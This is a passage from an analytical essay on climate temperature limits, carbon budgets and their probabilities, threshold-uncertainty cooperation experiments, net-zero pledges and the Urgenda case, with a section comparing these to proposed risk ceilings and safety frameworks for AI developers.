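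(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.63 × 1,000 − 220 ≈ 34 billion tonnes.

The published budget for an 83% chance of staying within the same temperature limit is 30 billion tonnes, less than a quarter of what the lower chance allows.

### How much the odds change

For 1.5°C, the IPCC's 2021 report gave a carbon budget, counted from the start of 2020, of 500 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying within the limit and 400 billion for a 67% chance. *Carbon Budget*, by Gieseke and Meinshausen, lists the same figures. The table compares them with the latest ones and shows how many years each budget would last if emissions stayed at their 2025 level of 42 billion tonnes a year.

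| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget from 2020 (billion tonnes) | Years | Budget from 2026 (billion tonnes) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 11.9 | 130 | 3.1 |
| 67% | 400 | 9.5 | 80 | 1.9 |
| 83% | 300 | 7.1 | 30 | 0.7 |

In 2020, raising the chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C from 50% to 83% meant emitting 200 billion fewer tonnes of CO2, or nearly five years of emissions. By 2026 the difference had fallen to about two and a half years of emissions, but that was most of what remained of the 50% budget. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. At that rate, the 83% budget ran out around September, while the 50% budget would last until about the end of 2028. People who disagree about whether the world has already used up the 1.5°C budget may simply be assuming different odds.

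A stricter temperature limit can allow more emissions than a looser one if a government accepts lower odds of meeting it. On the latest figures, a government that wants a 67% chance of staying below 1.7°C can allow 390 billion tonnes of CO2, while one that accepts a 10% chance of staying below 1.5°C can allow 480 billion. Similarly, an 83% chance of staying below 2°C allows about as much CO2 as a 50% chance of staying below 1.8°C (690 and 680 billion tonnes).

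The percentages understate the uncertainty because they cover only how much warming each tonne of CO2 causes in the short run. The budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller depending on what happens to methane and other non-CO2 emissions, which is more than the entire budget for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C. If scientists also allow for delayed warming and poorly understood feedbacks, some of the budgets for a high chance of staying within a low limit become negative.

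Air pollution further complicates the budget, because it reflects sunlight and cools the planet. Between the 2021 report and the latest update, the even-odds budget shrank by about 370 billion tonnes, although the world had emitted only about 250 billion. Most of the remaining reduction came from a higher estimate of how much warming to expect as countries clean up their air. According to Actuarial Post's *Actuaries and scientists call for a Planetary Solvency plan*, this pollution currently offsets around 0.5°C of warming.

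### The objection from risk professionals

A few months before the Paris conference, King, Schrag and colleagues argued in *Climate Change* that governments should assess warming the way insurers and military planners assess other dangers. The British Foreign Office had commissioned the work from experts in Britain, the United States, China and India. King and colleagues wanted governments to start with the outcomes people most want to avoid, then ask how likely those outcomes are.

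Simon Sharpe, who managed the project, later explained the approach using the example of a frog in slowly heating water. If the frog asks what is most likely to happen next, it learns that the water will get slightly warmer, but if it asks about the worst that could happen, it learns that it could boil to death. That is unlikely in the next five minutes but is becoming more likely all the time.

A climate forecast that gives only the most likely temperature in 2100 leaves out both less likely, more severe warming and any warming after that date. On the highest emissions path that King and colleagues considered, warming of 7°C was very unlikely by 2100 but became more likely than not during the following century. At around 7°C, hot areas such as northern India could have a more than 50% chance each year of heat that is potentially lethal even to people resting in the shade.

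In the foreword, a British minister asks of such effects, "What probability of their occurrence can we tolerate?" The assessment doesn't give a number, but it offers a benchmark from insurance. European rules require insurers to guard against threats to their solvency that have a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year. Some people argue that a stable climate deserves at least as much protection as an insurance company. David Hare, a former president of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, Britain's professional body for people who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, wrote in the same volume that climate policy should limit the probability of a very bad outcome to "an acceptably small value".

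The insurance benchmark is looser than it sounds, because it applies to each year separately. An insurer with a 0.5% chance of failing every year for a century has a

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

chance of failing at some point. That isn't very far from even odds. It may be tolerable for insurers, since customers can move to another company, but nobody can move to another climate. For a harm that people cannot reverse, a ceiling for the whole century would be clearer than one for each year.

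*Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a report from the same actuaries' institute and the University of Exeter, objects to even odds directly. The institute's presidents write in the introduction that commonly used net-zero budgets give only a 50/50 chance of keeping warming well below 2°C. They say few people recognise this, and they consider such odds unreasonable given the dangers. The report concludes that policymakers have probably accepted much more risk than is commonly realised. It recommends an independent risk assessment every year, possibly for the UN Security Council, with no government veto over the contents.

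The presidents are right that the odds deserve more attention, but a 50% chance of exceeding a temperature limit is not a 50% chance of disaster. On the latest figures, the 130 billion tonnes that give a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C also give a 90% chance of staying below 1.6°C. A 50% chance of exceeding 1.5°C may be reasonable if another tenth of a degree does little damage, but much less so if it could set off the loss of the Greenland ice sheet or another irreversible change. Trust and colleagues believe that warming above 1.5°C risks several such changes, and that one could trigger others.

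Their argument therefore requires a limit on the probability of harm, and a better chance of meeting a temperature limit is only part of that. The actuaries haven't supplied a number either. In slides from January 2025, the institute (IFoA 2025) describes its "risk appetite" as an aim to minimise the risk of significant societal disruption. This identifies a harm, but a government can't use "minimise" to judge how much risk is too much or when it has done enough.

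### Why governments might have left the odds out

One objection is that a probability would have been harder to agree on. In 2009 large emerging economies accepted a temperature limit partly because it left open how much carbon the world could burn. Adding a probability would have settled much of that question. On the latest figures, a 50% chance of staying below 2°C allows a carbon budget of 1,050 billion tonnes, while an 83% chance allows 690 billion, a difference of more than eight years of current emissions. Governments that were unwilling to negotiate a carbon budget would have had the same reasons to avoid negotiating a probability.

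An explicit probability is also embarrassing for governments. A president who accepts a one-in-three chance of exceeding 1.5°C has to explain to the Marshall Islands why that is good enough, but nobody has to explain odds that stay in a scientific table. Supporters of an explicit tolerance would answer that governments accept some probability of failure anyway, and that people who bear the risk are entitled to know what it is. This seems right in principle, though it doesn't show that every government would have signed a treaty with a probability in it in 2015.

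Probabilities are hard to communicate as well. Speed & Scale's *What Is Our Carbon Budget?*, a page from a group promoting a plan to cut emissions, cites the IPCC's 2021 table but pairs 400 billion tonnes with a 50% chance instead of 67%. It also wrongly describes the 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C as a chance of keeping the planet "inhabitable".

Even specialists leave out the odds when they address the public. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project announced that 150 billion tonnes of CO2 remained before warming reaches 1.5°C, without giving a probability. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists the project's previous budget as 170 billion tonnes, which was the amount for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

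A temperature limit is easier to check than a probability limit, because a single outcome can't show what the probability was. If warming reaches 2.1°C, governments can say that they planned for an 83% chance of staying below 2°C and were unlucky. To judge that excuse, people would have to examine the emissions plans and the calculations behind them.

However, governments could have kept a simple headline number and stated the odds less prominently. The IPCC already defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Promising to make it "very likely" that warming stays below 2°C would have added two words to the treaty. It would also have cut the carbon budget substantially, to 600 billion tonnes on the latest figures. The difficulty of communicating the odds is therefore a fairly weak reason for leaving them out, and the difficulty of agreeing on them is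 a much stronger one.

### Proposed ceilings for AI

Several proposals for AI start with the probability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a ceiling of about one in 100 million per year on the chance that AI causes human extinction. The reasoning is by comparison with nuclear power, where regulators limit the yearly chance of a meltdown. Since extinction would be far worse than a meltdown, the ceiling should be far lower. Regulators would enforce it, and developers would have to show that their systems met it. Over a century, the ceiling allows a total risk of roughly

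100 × 1/100,000,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Russell's figure specifies a harm, a period and a probability, the three parts of a risk tolerance. But extrapolating from meltdowns to extinction depends on how much worse extinction is, and there is no agreed way to measure that. A critic could use much the same comparison to defend one in a billion or one in a million.

The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a highly advanced AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, where some scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 account by the writer Pearl Buck, Compton recalled that the project would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million.

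Compton's three in a million was the risk he would tolerate, but the Compton constant is an estimate of risk and sets no limit on it. Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated it and got similar answers, the results would create political pressure for international safety rules. His own estimate is above 90%, which would exceed any limit a government could plausibly defend. He would calculate the risk first and leave the acceptable level for later, whereas Russell starts with the acceptable level.

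Campos and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit SaferAI, don't derive their example of a 10% yearly limit on AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. As a real policy it would be lax, since over ten years it allows a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of at least one such attack. They think regulators should set the actual tolerance through a democratic process. Until regulators do, developers should set their own after consulting the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other dangerous industries.

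The framework also has a step that resembles converting a temperature limit into a carbon budget. Developers would translate the tolerance into measurable thresholds for what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. For a given tolerance, a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, and any two of tolerance, capability and safeguards determine the third. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice a developer might have to limit the model's capabilities.

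Converting an accepted probability of catastrophe into a limit on a model's capabilities would mean breaking a scenario into steps and asking experts about each one. For example, a panel might decide which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. This depends much more on judgement than the climate conversion, which uses a measured relation between tonnes emitted and degrees of warming. Experts may also be unable to estimate the probabilities at all.

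A tolerance for society as a whole also has to be divided among developers. If ten developers each treat one in 100 million as their own allowance, the total risk could be one in 10 million. The British regulators who certified Concorde faced a similar problem and gave each possible failure an equal share of the allowed risk. Governments have never agreed on how to divide the carbon budget.

The less ambitious *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by researchers at Berkeley, recommends thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception and discrimination, but no single ceiling on the probability of catastrophe. It advises policymakers and companies to aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because data on AI risks are limited and the technology changes quickly. Separate thresholds are easier to start using than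 a single ceiling, but they don't specify how much total risk is acceptable.

### What developers had stated by 2025

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated these frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented a process for choosing one.

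Most companies did describe harms they wanted to prevent, and some were quite specific:

- xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but set no tolerance for loss of control.
- OpenAI's definition of severe harm was thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Meta listed catastrophic outcomes for each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.
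- Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part, and attached no explicit criteria for acceptable risk to misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Several AI companies went a step further than the Paris Agreement by specifying the harm, but they did not specify how likely it could be before they would stop. A reader cannot tell from OpenAI's definition whether the company would accept a 1% chance of thousands of deaths or only a one-in-a-million chance.

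The low scores call for some caution. SaferAI based the rating's criteria on its own framework, so a company could score badly partly because it manages risk differently. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the AI company that came third. And the rating covers companies' written commitments rather than what they do. But these problems don't affect the finding about probabilities, which anyone can check by reading the companies' frameworks.

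Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit risk tolerance would make it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards. Anthropic and OpenAI both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Under Anthropic's clause, if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because the additional risk it created would be small. Each company could follow this reasoning correctly while the total risk kept rising. With a fixed ceiling on total risk, people could at least tell when it had risen too far.

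The missing probabilities also affect how the law can be enforced. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. It remains unclear what counts as a violation, but a developer can't violate its framework by exceeding an acceptable level of risk that it never stated.

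## Whether the targets changed emissions and policy

The Jaegers expected a common temperature target to help countries act together, while Geden expected it to help them delay action. Nobody can observe how the last thirty years would have gone without the target to find out who was right. But economists have tested part of the argument in experiments with students playing for money, and governments and companies have had more than ten years to respond to the Paris Agreement.

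### A danger point in the laboratory

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes a game that 400 students played in groups of ten at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The instructions did not mention climate change. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, enough for ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Players also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody could end up owing money.

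The cheap chips stand for ordinary emissions cuts and the expensive ones for removing CO2 from the air. Ten players can buy only 100 cheap chips, so the group also needs expensive ones. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns only €0.50 in total to the group, so the only good reason to buy one is to avoid the €15 loss.

If all ten players buy 15 chips, each spends €6 and ends up with

20 + 11 − 6 + 150 × 0.05 = €32.50.

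If nine players buy 15 chips and the tenth buys none, the group has only 135, and the tenth player gets

20 + 11 + 135 × 0.05 − 15 = €22.75.

A player who free-rides therefore loses almost €10. Players who trust the others to buy 15 chips each are better off doing the same, so they face a coordination problem.

The incentives change completely under threshold uncertainty, which means not knowing at what level a dangerous change begins. In another version of the game, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after the players had bought their chips, and any number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. The group was certain to be safe only with 200 chips, for which each player had to spend all €11 and would end up with €30. But a player who bought only the cheap chips, while the other nine bought everything, could expect

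20 + 10 + 190 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 15 = €38.

The ten missing chips create only a 10% chance of the loss, and the player saves €10. If everyone reasons this way, the group buys 100 chips, the loss is certain, and each player ends up with €20. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person gains by not cooperating but everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates.

Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Neither was binding. Ten groups played each version:

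| What players did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average proposal for the group | Average total pledged | Average total bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Players cooperated just as well when they did not know how large the loss would be. When they did not know the threshold, they proposed more than in the other versions, pledged less than that, and bought about half of what they pledged. With a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they pledged, and both failures happened because a single player bought far fewer. When only the threshold was unknown, 82% broke their pledges, and the most common choice was to buy exactly ten chips, the number of cheap ones.

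### How precisely players need to know the threshold

A follow-up experiment tested smaller amounts of uncertainty. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, the theory predicts a dividing line. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range W chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/W. An expensive chip is then worth buying for a selfish player only if

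15 ÷ W + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means that W can be at most about 15.8 chips. The results from 500 students fit this well:

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the six other groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the third row, where the range was only ten chips wider, every group suffered the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups, which would mean the two papers are not fully independent.

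The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. With a loss of €100 instead of €15, the formula gives a line of about 105 chips, and cooperation could last even with the widest range in the table. The experiments did not test losses that large, but in theory people who fear the outcome enough can cooperate without knowing exactly where the danger begins.

Scientists might eventually narrow the range for the climate by detecting early warning signs of an abrupt change. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They played in groups of six, and each player started with $40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, they lost 90% of their remaining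 money.

Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uninformed groups unexpectedly learned that it lay in a narrower range:

| What the group knew about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| $84 to $156 after the fifth round | 38% |
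| $108 to $132 after the fifth round | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on the chance of avoiding the loss was not statistically significant, but with ten groups in each version, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. A group with the precise warning could have made itself completely safe by contributing $132, or $22 per player. Only two of the ten groups paid that much. Most aimed for about $120, which left them with an even chance of the loss.

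Uncertainty hurt cooperation less in this game than in the German ones. Groups that never learned more about the threshold still contributed $101 on average, compared with $119 for groups that knew it. Playing several rounds may have helped, because people could see whether others were keeping their promises. The rules were also more forgiving. The threshold's possible range started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk of loss, whereas the first 100 chips in the German game did nothing to prevent it.

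### Peer review of pledges

The Paris Agreement also has countries review one another's progress on their pledges. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether such a review makes people contribute more. The experiment put 195 students in groups of five and gave each student five cheap chips and fifteen expensive ones. A group that contributed 50 chips or fewer was certain to lose €20 per player, and the chance of the loss fell steadily to zero at 100 chips.

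This time the group adopted an official target, the median of its members' proposals. Players then pledged and contributed. In three of the four versions they also graded one another from 1 to 6, as German schools do, but the grades didn't affect anyone's payment.

Review led players to set higher targets and, as a result, to pledge more, but contributions changed less. Grading before or midway through the contributions had no clear effect on them. When players knew they would be graded at the end, contributions were 19% higher than without review, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Such an increase would still be worth having, since it reduced the average chance of the loss from 84% to 62%. But in every version, the average contribution was below the average pledge, which was below the average target. Players also gave themselves better grades than the others gave them.

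### Why an agreed number is different from a known danger point

The players who succeeded in these experiments knew exactly where the danger began. Governments cannot learn this from the 2°C limit, as Hurlstone and colleagues also point out. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted the limit to come from science because no one would cooperate out of fear of a threshold chosen by politicians.

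The experiments also had publicly known targets that each group chose together, which are closer to the 2°C limit. The target was the median proposal in the review experiment and the average proposal in the Australian game. Groups with an uncertain threshold still contributed less than their own targets, which counts against the idea that agreeing on a number is enough. A player saves €1 by leaving out a chip whether or not the group has a target.

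The result counts less against the Jaegers' actual argument, which relied on clean technology getting cheaper as more countries buy it. In the games, an expensive chip always cost €1, however many the other players had bought. The games also left out voters, companies and campaigners, who can use a numeric target to put pressure on a government. Students who will never meet again also have less to lose from breaking a promise than governments that negotiate every year.

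Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. Talking about dangerous climate change may therefore have encouraged cooperation, even though nobody could say exactly where the danger began.

Barrett and Dannenberg think treaties should change countries' incentives directly. The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. A treaty on oil pollution from ships set technical tanker standards that became more valuable to each country as others adopted them. The Jaegers hoped for this situation, but the tanker treaty created it with an equipment standard rather than a limit on the total amount of oil in the sea.

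### From 1.5°C to net-zero targets

The temperature limits have had their clearest effect on what governments and companies promise. In the IPCC's 2018 pathways for 1.5°C, CO2 emissions fall by roughly 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. These pathways gave governments and companies dates they could adopt for their own emissions.

According to Hale (2023), essentially no net-zero targets existed before the Paris Agreement, but by 2023 national targets covered more than 90% of the world economy. *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (2026) traces the idea from the IPCC's 2018 report to national pledges and laws, which helped make net zero "a focal point for long-term climate ambition". Companies then set their own targets, encouraged by large investors and by schemes that set standards for them.

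Net Zero Tracker, a research project that Hale co-leads, has counted these targets since 2020. The figures in Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) include targets similar to net zero:

| | Number tracked | With a target in 2020 | With a target in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories | 198 | 127 | 137 |
| States and regions | 722 | 73 | 212 |
| Large cities | 1,185 | 155 | 331 |
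| Large listed companies | 1,957 | 417 | 1,246 |

Most of the countries had a target by 2020, although some of the larger economies set theirs later. National targets covered 68% of world GDP in December 2020 and 91% at a later count, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *net zero tracker report finds major credibility gaps remain*. The number of companies with a target has tripled since 2020.

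The timing suggests that the 1.5°C goal mattered. Net Zero Tracker's *About & Contact* (2024) says that net-zero targets multiplied especially after the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. But governments could have adopted such targets without the lower limit, since halting warming at any temperature requires net zero and the Paris Agreement already aimed for it in the second half of the century. The 1.5°C limit mainly made the date earlier.

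Many of the targets are still weak. Of the national targets, 73% are now in law or formal policy, up from 67% a year earlier. Among companies with a net-zero target, 78% have a plan to reach it, but only 11% meet all seven of the tracker's minimum standards. The total number of targets did not grow in the past year. Among the world's 50 largest listed companies, the tracker found more weakening or dropping their targets than strengthening them, mostly since 2024. National targets now cover at least 76% of global emissions, compared with at least 83% at the earlier count, probably because the United States has abandoned its own.

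### Emissions and projected warming since Paris

Emissions have kept growing since 2015, though more slowly. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports the latest figures from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which compares emissions each year with what the temperature limits require. Greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016. In 2025 they came to 58.4 billion tonnes, counting other gases by their warming effect relative to CO2. If they had gone on growing at the earlier rate for those ten years, they would have reached about

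58.4 × (1.017 ÷ 1.008)¹⁰ ≈ 63.8 billion tonnes.

The slowdown therefore amounts to a little over 5 billion tonnes a year, roughly 9% of current emissions. That is substantial, but to cut CO2 by 45% by 2030, the world needed emissions to have fallen considerably by 2025.

Total emissions may have fallen very slightly in 2025, by less than UNEP can measure reliably. A drop of about half a billion tonnes in land-use emissions, partly due to fewer wildfires than in 2024, offset a rise in CO2 from fossil fuels. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, also reports that over the past decade 63 countries reduced their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

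Projected warming has improved more than emissions have. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for 3°C to 3.5°C of warming, according to a UNEP press text in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. *5 years of fighting climate change haven't done much* (Fraser, Borenstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Climate Action Tracker, an independent group that assesses governments' climate policies, found that projected warming fell by a full degree in the first five years after Paris and has not fallen further since.

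Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with a plausible range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C. The central estimate is the same as the group's 2021 projection. If every government met its targets for 2030 and 2035, warming would be 2.6°C. If they also met their binding long-term targets, it would be 2.1°C, and with every announced net-zero target it would be 1.9°C. Much of the apparent progress towards the Paris goals therefore depends on what governments have promised to do after 2035.

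Small changes in these projections mean very little, as the last three years show:

| Published | UNEP, if countries meet their pledges | UNEP, current policies | Climate Action Tracker, current policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C | 2.7°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered its warming projection, but attributed 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method and expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. It concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". A year later, UNEP's projection of warming under the pledges was back at 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker attributes the rise in its own projection from 2.6°C to 2.7°C mostly to updated data rather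 than new policies.

### Other explanations for the improvement

A full degree is too large a change to be noise, but the Paris Agreement is only one possible cause. Another is that clean technology became cheap. According to UNEP, solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than in even the most optimistic forecasts. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) finds that clean technologies are spreading because they increasingly cost less than fossil fuels, and that progress is fast only in sectors where they already do. Electric cars are on course to make up more than a quarter of new car sales in 2026, while industry and much of transport still rely heavily on fossil fuels.

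Many of the students who faced an uncertain threshold did much the same, buying their ten cheap chips and no expensive ones. If fear of passing 2°C were driving decisions, governments would also be paying for expensive cuts on a large scale, but few are.

However, climate policy contributed to the fall in solar panel prices. Governments subsidised solar power when it was expensive, and manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as the market grew. Some of those governments were trying to meet climate goals, and others wanted new industries or less imported fuel. The Energy Transitions Commission also credits some of the progress in heavy industry to carbon pricing, which began in Europe and which China and India are increasingly copying. The targets may therefore be part of the reason technology became cheaper, but nobody has measured how large a part.

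Events unrelated to climate policy also affect emissions. China's industrial boom in the 2000s raised the average growth rate of emissions before the Paris Agreement, so some slowdown was likely even without the agreement. Pandemic lockdowns cut fossil CO2 emissions by 7% in 2020. *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) reports an estimated fall of 0.4% in 2026, which researchers attribute partly to solar and wind power and partly to the conflict with Iran.

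Part of the improvement in the projections may only reflect errors in the earlier forecasts. Fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. If the 2015 forecasts were too high to begin with, correcting them lowers projected warming without anyone having changed their behaviour.

### Attempts to isolate the effect of the targets

According to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering the projections. UNEP may be right, but comparing the world before and after 2015 can't establish this. Barrett and Dannenberg pointed out in 2016 that researchers can never observe what emissions would have been without the agreement. Almost every country joined at about the same time, so there is no similar group of non-members to compare them with.

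To estimate the effect of the American withdrawal, Climate Action Tracker removes the American pledge and net-zero target from its projections, which adds 0.06°C to 0.07°C of warming. This calculation assumes that the United States would have kept its promises, so it can't show whether the temperature targets changed emissions.

Whether countries meet their pledges isn't much evidence either, because a country can meet a weak enough pledge without doing anything. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) observed that countries on track for their pledges have typically set unambitious ones, which allow much higher emissions than the countries were heading for anyway.

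Researchers have more evidence to use when they study pledges than when they study emissions. *The net zero wave* records when states and the world's largest listed companies adopted net-zero targets between 2015 and 2023, and how robust those targets were. Such data can show who adopted targets first and whether companies followed their governments, but not how many would have adopted a climate target without the Paris Agreement or how much less they emit because of their targets. Benveniste and colleagues looked for effects of aspirational goals in other environmental agreements and also found little evidence of them.

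A temperature limit can reduce emissions only if it changes policy and the policy works. UNEP reports evidence that climate policies do reduce emissions. There is much less evidence that the limits changed the policies, apart from cases such as the European goal for 2050, which the EU derived from the 2°C limit, and a few court-ordered cuts. The timing also counts against a large effect from the stricter 1.5°C limit. Projected warming fell most between 2015 and 2020, before 1.5°C had fully replaced 2°C as the main goal and before most of the companies had set targets. It stopped falling as the promises multiplied. Promises made in 2021 may not have had time to affect emissions, because power stations and factories last for decades, and policies might have weakened further without the 1.5°C goal. The figures don't yet give much support to either possibility.

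Governments have so far behaved roughly as the experiments would predict. UNEP estimates that keeping warming below 2°C, with a 66% chance, would require a 24% cut in emissions between 2025 and 2035. The latest pledges amount to 11–15%, and current policies would deliver less than that. Uncertainty about the threshold is one possible reason for the shortfall, but governments also break promises when the danger is clear. Either way, the 2°C limit has not removed the incentive to leave the expensive cuts to others.

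For AI, nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of a model, and researchers disagree about whether this would happen at all. If governments agreed on a number anyway, a developer that slightly exceeded it would keep the commercial gain and share the small extra risk with everyone else. Having few leading developers would not be enough to solve this problem, because cooperation failed in the experiments even in groups of five or ten. The size of the possible loss gives more reason for hope. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, people can tolerate more uncertainty about a threshold when they would lose more by crossing it, and they would lose everything in human extinction. This helps only if decision-makers believe the danger is real. If they don't, an agreed number would need penalties for exceeding it, like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

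## Whether the targets made governments and companies answerable

No court can order the whole world to stay below 2°C. To hold a government or company to a temperature limit, someone has to convert the limit into a duty for that government or company, and a law has to make the duty binding. Geden thought governments could always avoid this because scientists have no formula for dividing the effort. In 2015 a Dutch court made the conversion anyway, and other courts have since tried similar conversions with mixed results.

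### From 2°C to an order against the Dutch State

Urgenda, a Dutch foundation whose name is short for "urgent agenda", sued the State on behalf of the country's residents. It wanted greenhouse gas emissions in 2020 to be 40% lower than in 1990, or at least 25% lower. The District Court in The Hague ordered a 25% cut in June 2015, and the Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2018. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) made it final a year before the deadline. The reasoning ran:

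2°C → 450 ppm → 25–40% for developed countries → 25% for the Netherlands.

Because the State didn't dispute the 2°C limit, the judges started from it and no one in court had to ask where it came from. The judges described it as a long-standing consensus among scientists and governments, although no scientific assessment had recommended it. Both sides also accepted that the world had a reasonable chance of staying within the limit if greenhouse gas concentrations were no more than 450 ppm of CO2 equivalent in 2100. The IPCC put that chance at more than 66%.

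The next step was the hardest, because it required a view on how much each country should cut. The IPCC had supplied one in 2007. In its scenario for 450 ppm, developed countries cut their emissions from 1990 levels by 25–40% by 2020 and by 80–95% by 2050. The split followed the principles of the climate convention, under which rich countries take the lead. Governments cited the 2020 range at successive climate conferences until 2015. None of those decisions was binding, but the Dutch Supreme Court treated them as evidence of a very wide consensus, which the country's judges must take into account when they interpret the European Convention on Human Rights.

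The State objected that the 25–40% range applied to developed countries as a group, and that the European Union had promised only 20%. The judges replied that each country is responsible for its own part. Dutch emissions per person were high, and the State had given no reason why the Netherlands should do less than the group. The State had itself aimed for 30% until 2011, and in 2009 a minister had told parliament that the range was "necessary to stay on a credible track" towards 2°C. The courts chose the bottom of the range to leave the government as much freedom as possible.

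The State's best argument was that a country that starts slowly can in principle make up for it by cutting emissions faster later. The State planned cuts of 49% by 2030 and 95% by 2050. But it didn't explain how it would speed up, and said only that there "are certainly possibilities". When the Court of Appeal asked what cut the State's planned path implied for 2020, the answer was 28%.

The legal duty came from the human rights convention, which protects life and private and family life, and which the Dutch constitution requires judges to apply. The State argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because it would let every country escape responsibility by pointing to the others. But the court stressed that politicians normally decide how to divide emissions cuts, and that judges may set a minimum only in "clear-cut cases". Urgenda was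 one because scientists had published a range of cuts for a group of countries, and governments had endorsed it for years.

### What Dutch emissions did

The order allowed emissions of 165.4 million tonnes in 2020. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (2022), the country emitted about 164 million, which was 25.5% less than in 1990. It had been far from the target a year earlier:

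| Year | Emissions (million tonnes) | Cut since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 220.5 | – |
| 2015 | 193.1 | 12% |
| 2019 | 180.1 | 18% |
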